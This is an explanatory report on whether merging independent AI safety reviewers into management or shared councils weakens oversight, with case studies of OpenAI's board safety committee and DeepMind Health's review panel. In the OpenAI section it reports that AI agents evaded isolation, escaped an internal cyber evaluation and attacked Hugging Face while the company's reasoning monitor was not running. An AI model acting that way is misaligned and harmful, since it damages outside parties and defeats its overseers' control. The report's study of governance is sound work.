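# Does merging independent AI safety review into management or shared councils defeat oversight?

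## What makes a safety reviewer independent, and three ways to merge one

Board committees, trusts, review panels, internal risk teams and assessors from outside organisations review the safety decisions of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026, some developers moved these reviewers under other executives or brought them inside the company. OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety in July (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Google scheduled a move of its roughly 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation for early September (DIGITIMES, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors",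 but researchers objected that they would see far less than the company had promised (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Such changes may defeat oversight, or they may help reviewers catch more problems and get more of them fixed by placing them closer to the work.

An independent oversight body is a person or group that reviews a company's safety decisions and is not controlled by the people who make them. Consolidation means merging a separate reviewer into management, a body that several companies share, or a single governing authority. Control comes in degrees, and a reviewer can be independent in some respects but not others.

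### Seven questions to ask of a reviewer

Most of the examples here come from two works. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, examined the choices a company faces when it sets up a group to promote the company's ethical behaviour. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve AI developers' public promises.

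1. Who appoints and removes the reviewer? Meta appoints the trustees behind its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, and the trustees appoint the board's members.
2. Who pays it? Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each board meeting they attended.
3. Whom does it report to? At Amazon, the team that tests models for critical capabilities reports a crossed threshold to the senior vice-president whose staff develop the model, along with the chief security officer and legal counsel.
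4. What can it see? If an OpenAI employee without prior approval contacts the embedded assessors from Apollo Research, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio reported. (OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to further employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.)
5. What can it decide? OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership may decide without it. The safety committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and require reports, but the framework gives the right to reverse a decision to the board itself. The board therefore holds a veto, the power to stop or delay a decision as opposed to advising on it.
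6. What can it publish? None of the twelve developers promised to let outside evaluators write their reports free of interference.
7. Who can abolish it? Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, amid protests over the choice of members.

### The three lines of defence

Companies in finance, aviation and many other industries already divide this work using a scheme called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI developers could use it.

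The first line consists of the people who take the risks and have the primary duty to keep them down. At an AI developer, these are the research leads and product managers who build a model, and the executive above them in charge of research or technology. The second line consists of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. These teams supply expertise that the builders lack, and they monitor and challenge the builders' work. One person, the chief risk officer, is accountable for the risk process. The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the company that examines the work of the other two lines and reports its findings to the board of directors.

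Internal audit reports to the board because non-executive directors, who hold no management post, work part-time and depend heavily on information from the executives they oversee. They need an ally inside the company whose reporting line (the chain of superiors who set a person's work, pay and promotion) does not include those executives.

In this scheme, only internal audit is outside management. A second-line risk team is already part of management, so it doesn't lose independence from management when a company moves it from one executive to another. The move may still change how freely the team can challenge the builders. Helping and checking are also hard to separate. Schuett counts a compliance team as second line if it only gives support, but as first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance.

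The scheme is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who had heard of it said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the sample was small and the result rests on perceptions.

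### Three forms of consolidation

A company that merges a reviewer into management places it under an executive who also answers for research, products or public policy. That executive sets the reviewer's priorities and budget, and can usually dissolve the unit. Whether the reviewer sees more of the company's work in exchange depends on where it is placed. DIGITIMES reported that Google employees feared the move to global affairs would weaken the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. Outsiders may also struggle to establish what happened. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

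Several companies can instead set up a shared council, a review body that serves all of them and that they usually fund or run. Schuett and colleagues point out that an external ethics board could contract with more than one company, which might help it build expertise and benefit from economies of scale. No single member could abolish the council at will, though a member could leave. The council would still depend on the companies that fund it, and as competitors in one industry they may want the same leniency.

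Consolidation into a single governing authority goes further: one body, often a government agency, takes over the work of several reviewers or combines duties that separate offices used to hold. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should in principle decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. They cite aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual manufacturers, sets the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. A single authority can hold every company to the same rule, but one bad appointment or budget cut weakens oversight of them all.

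### Why a company might merge its reviewers

The most obvious reason to put reviewers inside the company is that insiders know more, and reviewers can only object to what they know about. Schuett and colleagues expect internal boards to learn things more easily because their members are better connected in the organisation and understand its norms. An outside auditor may lack context, and the company may not want to share sensitive material such as ongoing research projects. An outside audit also typically examines a model at one point in time, while the model keeps changing.

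A reviewer's influence also depends on when they get involved. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers do most of their risk work before the final training run: describe how a model could cause harm, fix the level of risk they will tolerate, set thresholds and predict which safeguards they will need. Only measurement and open-ended testing remain for later. A reviewer who works beside the researchers can shape those plans while they are still easy to change, but one who arrives shortly before the launch, when the model is trained and the release date is set, can do little more than approve or reject the release. Schuett notes that people in other industries often complain that internal audit steps in too late.

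People who know both advanced AI and risk management are also scarce. In 2022, Schuett described AI-specific internal auditing as a profession in its infancy. Critics of the three lines in banking observed that second-line staff often lacked the skill to challenge the traders and managers they were supposed to check. Part-time outsiders have a similar difficulty because they have little time to understand a complicated product. Axon's ethics board, for example, held two official meetings a year, with occasional contact in between. If a company can find only a handful of competent reviewers, splitting them between two bodies may leave both weak.

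Merging can also make one person clearly responsible. Campos and colleagues want every major risk to have a "risk owner", a named person who manages it. Schuett warns that dividing responsibility between executives tends to dilute it, and he quotes a complaint about the three lines: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Two teams can each assume that the other is covering a risk, and teams that count on an ethics board to assess a model may assess it less thoroughly themselves.

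### Why merging can weaken the check

The people who build and sell a product have an incentive to put profit before caution, and a reviewer who joins them takes on some of that incentive. Critics cited by Schuett say that risk staff in banks were too close to the profit-seekers and came to share their appetite for risk. Capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews, begins this way, without anyone having to give a corrupt order. Schuett and colleagues expect members of an internal ethics board to find it much harder to play an adversarial role, and to have less protection when they recommend something management dislikes.

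Merging also removes a second check. Two reviewers have a shared blind spot when a common cause, such as the same data or the same boss, makes both miss the same problem. In one known mechanism, a risk team may not realise that it sees only what the builders choose to show it. The usual remedy is to combine several imperfect checks, which helps only to the extent that they fail on different problems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which studies AI systems that developers use only internally, proposes layered checks of this kind, including a dedicated board to oversee decisions about internal use and a dedicated team to supervise that use. Both bodies would be inside the company, so separation does not always require outsiders.

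The final argument for outside boards is that management can disband an internal one whenever it likes. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because outside boards have ended just as quickly. Google's external council lasted a week. At Axon, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A contract can make an external board's rulings binding, but Schuett and colleagues concede that even then the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is contractual liability. The Axon members were, however, free to resign publicly, and by doing so they let everyone know that something had gone wrong.

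The arguments for merging support something less than a full merger. The argument from information supports placing the reviewer inside the company, but not under the executive whose launch it reviews. Internal audit, for example, works inside the company but reports to the board. An independent board can also send some of its members to research meetings as liaisons, as Schuett and colleagues suggest. The argument for one accountable owner concerns who manages a risk, and Campos and colleagues ask for a risk owner together with board-level oversight and an independent audit function. Scarcity of experts is the harder problem, since a company cannot staff a second body without enough of them.

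### A worked example

How good does a merged reviewer have to be? The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that two separate reviewers each miss 20% of serious problems. Let *p* be that miss rate, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one reviewer has no bearing on whether the other misses too, and 1 if they always miss the same problems. The chance that both miss a given problem is

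p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that both reviewers miss by coincidence, and the rest is what their shared blind spots add. With ρ at 0, the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With ρ at 0.5, it misses 4% plus half of 16%, or 12%, three times as many. With ρ at 1, it misses the full 20%, because the second reviewer catches nothing the first one misses.

Suppose the company merges the two into one better-informed reviewer who misses only 10%. Solving 0.04 + 0.16ρ = 0.10 gives ρ = 0.375, so the merged reviewer catches more than the separate pair only when the correlation is above 0.375. This threshold is sensitive to how much the merger improves the reviewer. If the merger cuts the miss rate only to 15%, the break-even correlation rises to about 0.69. A company can therefore lose most of the benefit of two reviewers without merging them, by giving both the same test results from the same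 staff.

But the company also has to act on the problems a reviewer finds. For example, a separate reviewer might find 80% of serious problems and have enough authority that the company acts on 90% of those findings, which deals with 72% of the problems. A merged reviewer who finds 90%, but whose superiors act on only 60% of the findings, deals with 54%. To match the separate reviewer, it would need action on 80% of its findings. Supporters of merging could fairly reply that the action rate may rise, because engineers listen to a colleague who raises a flaw early. That is possible, and it is an empirical question. What a reviewer can see mainly affects how much it finds, while its reporting line and veto affect how much the company acts on, so a merger can improve one and damage the other.

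### What developers had promised by the end of 2025

Oversight was already weak before the mergers of 2026. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve developers' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. California's SB-53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it.

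The researchers used 65 weighted criteria derived from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance) and scored each developer on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%. One researcher drafted the governance scores, another drafted the rest, and two more reviewed everything. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

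On governance the median was 20%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would have reached 75%, the widest such gap in any of the four dimensions. Better arrangements were therefore available, and most companies had not written them into their frameworks. Two of the criteria bear directly on independent review:

| Developer | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
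|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 10% or less | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, NVIDIA | 10% or less | 0% |

The two developers with a strong board committee on paper promised no internal audit. Their directors had the authority to intervene, but no documented source of the independent information that internal audit, the third line, is meant to provide. OpenAI's framework lets the board's committee demand reports, but those reports would come from the leadership the committee oversees.

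These scores measure documents, as the researchers acknowledge. A company with good habits but terse documents scores low. So does one that has an audit department but leaves it out of its AI framework. Schuett noted in 2022 that all the big technology companies seemed to have internal audit, so the zeros for Meta and Amazon don't reliably show that they lack it. A company may also break its promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The researchers also disclose a small conflict of interest, since their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The scores are already partly out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they cover.

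Even so, comparing successive versions of Google DeepMind's framework revealed a change without any need to interview the company. The second version named three councils that might review safety decisions. In the third, the company replaced all three names with "appropriate governance function". A reader of both versions cannot tell whether Google had merged the councils, renamed them or left them as they were.

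## OpenAI: the board's safety committee and the safety teams beneath it

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors.

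Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the board to resign, Fortune (2023) reported, and mass departures looked likely within days. Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to a New Yorker investigation that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. The directors still had all their legal powers. But an AI company consists largely of its researchers and the money that pays for their computers, and both can go elsewhere, so a board that holds out may end up controlling very little.

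The episode is weaker evidence about safety than its reputation suggests. OpenAI told its staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with its safety practices. Emmett Shear, one of two interim chief executives that week, wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety", according to the Wired article *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Employees and investors reversed the removal of a popular chief executive, which doesn't show that they would have reversed a decision to hold back a dangerous model. They might have accepted a delayed release, which would have hurt them much less.

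Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, attributes the dismissal to a lack of information. In a 2024 interview covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said the board could not make sure the company was doing the right thing without information it could trust. The events are still disputed, but by her account the board's trouble began with poor information, well before anyone defied its decision.

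In November 2026 Nilay Patel of The Verge asked Toner on the podcast *Decoder* whether she would do it again. "Of course," she answered, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), adding that the directors had known it would be painful. Asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she said people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. She favours different structures that involve more people with more perspectives. Her argument applies even to an honest executive, who can still misjudge what a board needs to hear.

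### How the safety committee became independent

Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board. Altman was one of the four directors on it. The other five members were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness (the team that tests models for catastrophic risks), safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine original members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company whose decisions they were examining. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

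The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, and one of its recommendations was to make itself independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new arrangement. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

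When the committee became independent, it lost the heads of the safety teams, who had an obvious conflict of interest as members but knew the models at first hand. The new committee would rely on briefings from company leadership, regular technical reports and "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together. This separated the committee from management but tied the staff who inform it more closely to the rest of the company.

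### The agreements with California and Delaware

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. A charity controlled the business, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in the change. They allowed it in October 2025 in return for commitments from OpenAI. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

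The commitments appear in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The main ones on safety are:

- The committee stays a committee of the Foundation and does not move to the company.
- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
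- It can require safeguards, or halt a release altogether, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend all of that board's meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of shareholders.

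Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). However, they add outside protection for those powers. The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, a court in San Francisco hears disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. The 2023 board had no such protection. But the agreements don't stop employees from resigning or investors from withholding money, which is how that board lost.

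### What the committee can stop

Before OpenAI releases a model, Altman or his designee hears the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group and decides whether the model is safe enough. Company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the results, and the committee can overrule the decision by delaying or blocking the release.

Neither state's agreement gives the Safety Advisory Group any part in this process, so its role depends on rules the company can rewrite. OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, makes the group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026 the company published a second, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB-53 and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that audits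 OpenAI's compliance with the agreements, points out that the new framework leaves out the group's responsibility. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, so on the coalition's reading, the company has kept the group's role out of the document that is easiest to enforce.

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the agreements, so the framework does not mention the committee's power to halt a release and leaves it to the full board to reverse a decision. The commitments to the states presumably prevail, but an employee who checked the framework to see who can stop a launch would get an outdated answer.

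The veto's scope is harder to establish because OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. The committee's most explicit power is over releases, but it also oversees model development, which could include training and internal tests. The distinction became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A veto that applies only to releases would not have covered that test.

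The committee has used its veto at least twice. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk, that the committee had formally requested a delay on two occasions and had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

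His testimony is the best evidence that the veto works. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it cannot tell whether the company gave up anything valuable. A short delay to a minor product would give management little reason to resist. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because executives who expect hard questions have a reason to run the tests before they ask for approval.

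### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation controls the company, but nearly the same people govern both. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreements, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026.

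Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board and that, in his government job, he would withdraw from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Because such experts are scarce, OpenAI's board gained expertise that the government's testing body partly lost.

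In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sounds independent of the company. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He doubts that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He roughly estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

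The states had required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and the *Report Card* counts his appointment as meeting that requirement about six weeks early. California's wording may be stricter. It calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's (NFP's) board. If "current" refers to October 2025, appointing a newcomer would not be enough, and someone already on the Foundation's board should have left the company's board. Delaware's version has no such wording.

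The overlap between the boards may still matter even though directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety, because the same directors are expected to pursue the company's commercial success in other discussions. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI's safeguard is annual training on the two sets of duties, given by its own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

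Some directors also have money at stake elsewhere. The *Report Card* cites evidence from *Musk v. Altman* that D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the safety committee in 2024, held shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreements. Such a holding gives him a financial interest in OpenAI's growth that the rule about the mission cannot remove, though it does not show that he ever voted for his own benefit.

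If the committee's three other members have stayed since 2024, three of its five members sit on both boards. This overlap may help, because directors who also sit on the company's board hear about products and deadlines while executives are still planning them. But Kolter's right to attend the company board's meetings gives him much of the same benefit without a duty to shareholders, so the case for further overlap is weak.

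### Safety moves under research

The committee depends on teams that test models and work out what could go wrong. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised these teams. It dissolved its Superalignment team, then its AGI Readiness team and, early in 2026, its Mission Alignment team, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Jan Leike, who helped found the Superalignment team, resigned in 2024, complaining that OpenAI was putting attractive products ahead of its safety culture.

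In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

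OpenAI had argued for bringing the teams together in 2024, when it wrote that closer ties between research, safety and policy would "strengthen collaboration". This applies the argument from early influence to safety staff and researchers under one executive. Critics answer that the executive who settles disputes between researchers and safety staff is now also responsible for the researchers' progress. Glaese may well settle these disputes fairly, but a safety researcher who loses one would have to appeal to someone above her to pursue it, and may decide not to because their promotion depends on her.

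A second dispute broke out in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team's work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Dent (2026) repeats the reported explanation in his title, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The company was preparing to go public. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to lead the team, would work on self-improving AI.

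An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. It sent the same statement to other outlets, including ETV Bharat, which reported it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial to her article.

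Both sides describe separate leads for separate risks, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. Oversight depends on who combines the separate findings. In the original article, Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does. That arrangement is reasonable if she has the time and staff to compare results across the risks, but it relies heavily on one person, and the July memo placed her organisation under Glaese.

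### The Hugging Face attack came first

The dates do not support a simple link between these changes and the attack on Hugging Face, though critics often connect them. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's own reports and press coverage. From 12 May, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were communicating on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, although the company meant to keep them apart. A team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance.

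On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The software that monitors models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

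Wired reported the merger on 10 July, so the new reporting line cannot explain decisions staff made in May and June. The *Report Card* dates the end of the preparedness team to just before the attack, but the Financial Times dates it to the end of July, after the attack. OpenAI's earlier decision to put safety under a research lead could have played a part. Showing that it did would require establishing that a more independent team would have seen the warnings and reacted differently.

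This history also gives little support to the case for merging. Supporters argue that people close to the work spot problems early, and on 27 June they had spotted one but misjudged it. A second group with a different boss might have asked why the activity should continue, though it would have needed to know about the activity first.

### Where the committee gets its information

It is unclear whether any information reaches the committee without passing through research management. Company leaders brief the committee, but they are part of management. Kolter sits in on the company's board meetings, where he gets the same information as its directors, who depend on executives for most of what they know. The committee's regular contact with the safety teams was the most promising independent source, but since July 2026 those teams have reported to an executive who is also responsible for research.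 They can still speak to the committee, but they may now be criticising their own superiors when they do.

The security team may be an exception, because Chen's memo concerned safety staff. OpenAI's embedded assessors, who began work in November 2026, could provide another route if their findings reach the committee unedited. Kolter and Christiano also have the technical background to read raw test results, so a polished summary is less likely to mislead them.

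The committee may not be using its strongest route. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The Foundation could therefore ask for engineers to work for the committee and run tests on its behalf. Their position would resemble that of internal auditors.

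*Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's oversight role. His description is still odd, because the Foundation has the right to overrule the company on safety.

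Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He later co-wrote the coalition's audit, so his disappointment is not evidence independent of the audit. But OpenAI could easily answer the criticism by publishing how many people work for the committee.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026?

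After the merger, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models more than once. In August its unreleased model Astra was approaching the "critical" level of cyber capability, at which the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development. The company paused some training and evaluation work, and on 18 August it announced it would add safeguards and update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had by then classed Astra as critical but had not written down which safeguards such a model needs.

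A month later, OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused its training and testing after reports of agents behaving unexpectedly. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner told NPR that the company had thought it was ready and was no longer sure, and she called the delay a good decision.

Whether these pauses support merging or separation depends on who ordered them:

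| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Two formal requests to delay a release, before mid-May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee |
| Advice not to stop the suspicious activity, 27 June | OpenAI's incident responders |
| Resumption of cyber evaluations, 7 July | Attributed only to OpenAI |
| Pause of some training and evaluation, August | Attributed only to OpenAI |
| Restart of the largest training run, 28 August | Attributed only to OpenAI |
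| Shelved release and paused training, September | Attributed only to OpenAI |

Neither Not For Private Gain nor the NPR interview identifies who ordered the pauses. Management could have ordered them without the committee, and the committee could have required the September delay over management's objections. The pauses are a success for the merged structure if safety staff persuaded Glaese or Chen to stop, since the staff then had influence with people who could halt a training run at once, but a success for the separate check if the committee required them. Publicity may also have been a large part of the reason, since the Hugging Face attack had been public for weeks by August and California's attorney general was investigating it by early September.

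OpenAI held back a flagship model while its rivals were racing to build their own, which rules out the strongest claim against the merger, that a company with its safety staff under research will never hold back a model. But the pauses don't show that the merged teams catch problems sooner. If the August safeguards had been good enough, OpenAI might not have needed to stop again in September. A separate team could have made the same mistake because, as Toner said, there is no settled science of developing these systems safely.

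The committee's role in the 28 August restart would be more revealing than its role in either pause, because the restart was a decision to go ahead. If the committee approved it, the independent reviewers accepted safeguards that the company had not yet written into its framework. If nobody asked the committee, its approval right may not cover training. That would matter because the agents behind the Hugging Face attack first learned during training to get around their restrictions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority in the annual public report it owes under the agreements.

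## Google: a health review panel closed and an AI risk team moved

OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to the people who build its models. Google made different changes at DeepMind, the London AI company it bought in 2014. In 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health business, and the business's outside review panel ended. In 2026 Google moved a team that tests its AI models out of DeepMind and into the department that deals with governments.

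### The panel DeepMind invited in

DeepMind launched DeepMind Health in February 2016 to build software for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its main product, Streams, was a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses when blood tests pointed to sudden kidney damage. In late 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test the app.

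Research Professional News describes the Independent Review Panel as DeepMind's response to concerns about this project, but the dates only partly support that. DeepMind announced the panel together with the health unit, two months before *New Scientist* criticised the data agreement in April 2016. According to the Science Media Centre, it did not ask the members to form the panel until June, so the criticism may have influenced whom it asked. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who chose them, said he wanted people who would "yell at us", because companies that open themselves to scrutiny change their practices.

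According to its first annual report (2017), the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had nine members, including Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist, and elected Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, as chair. None had worked with Suleyman before. They were unpaid, signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press at any time. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. After they spent £59,315 in the first year, DeepMind agreed to increase the budget.

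Few reviewers of any company have been so free to investigate it and speak about what they found. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies that work with sensitive data to adopt the same approach. However, the panel had no veto and could only recommend changes.

### What the panel found and what DeepMind changed

Lawyers commissioned by the panel concluded that DeepMind had only processed the Royal Free records on the hospital's behalf, which left the hospital legally responsible for them. They found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence. A security firm found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of low severity and one of medium. The panel itself criticized the unclear wording of the original data agreement, which DeepMind had already replaced, and DeepMind's failure to explain its links with Google to the public.

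Days before the report appeared in July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records. The panel had nearly complete access to DeepMind, but it had no authority to review the hospital and had declined to comment on the hospital's conduct.

After the panel briefed journalists, Quartz reported that its members did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data. As supporters of merging would expect, part-time reviewers can struggle with a technical subject even when they have good access.

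By June 2018, when the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published its second report, DeepMind had made several changes:

- It published its new contracts with hospital trusts in Taunton and Yeovil.
- It appointed a new head of information governance with long experience of the NHS.
- It set up a group of more than 50 patients and carers to advise it, and consulted the public on its values.
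- It added a warning to Streams for when a phone loses its signal, and replaced an ambiguous yes-or-no question about who would see a patient with three clearer options.
- It limited how often a device could try to log in, and planned further security fixes.

The panel can't take credit for all of this, because the ICO and the press were also pressing DeepMind on data governance at the time. The changes to Streams and the security fixes are easier to trace to the panel, because consultants it hired had recommended them. In those cases, at least, DeepMind acted on the recommendations of an outside body that had no veto.

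The panel had much less success with questions about Google. In 2017 it had asked DeepMind to explain its relationship with Google to the public, and a year later it found that DeepMind still had not done so. It also asked how the health business would make money. Above all, it asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to break its promises, or whether a new chief executive could drop them: "could this all be ended?" It recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

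Meanwhile, the terms of the panel's own work had changed:

| | July 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Suleyman | DeepMind's head of applied AI, from names put forward by the chair and a DeepMind representative |
| What members are paid | Nothing | £6,157 a year |
| What the panel can publish | Anything, at any time | Anything, but outside the annual report DeepMind gets at least five working days' notice |
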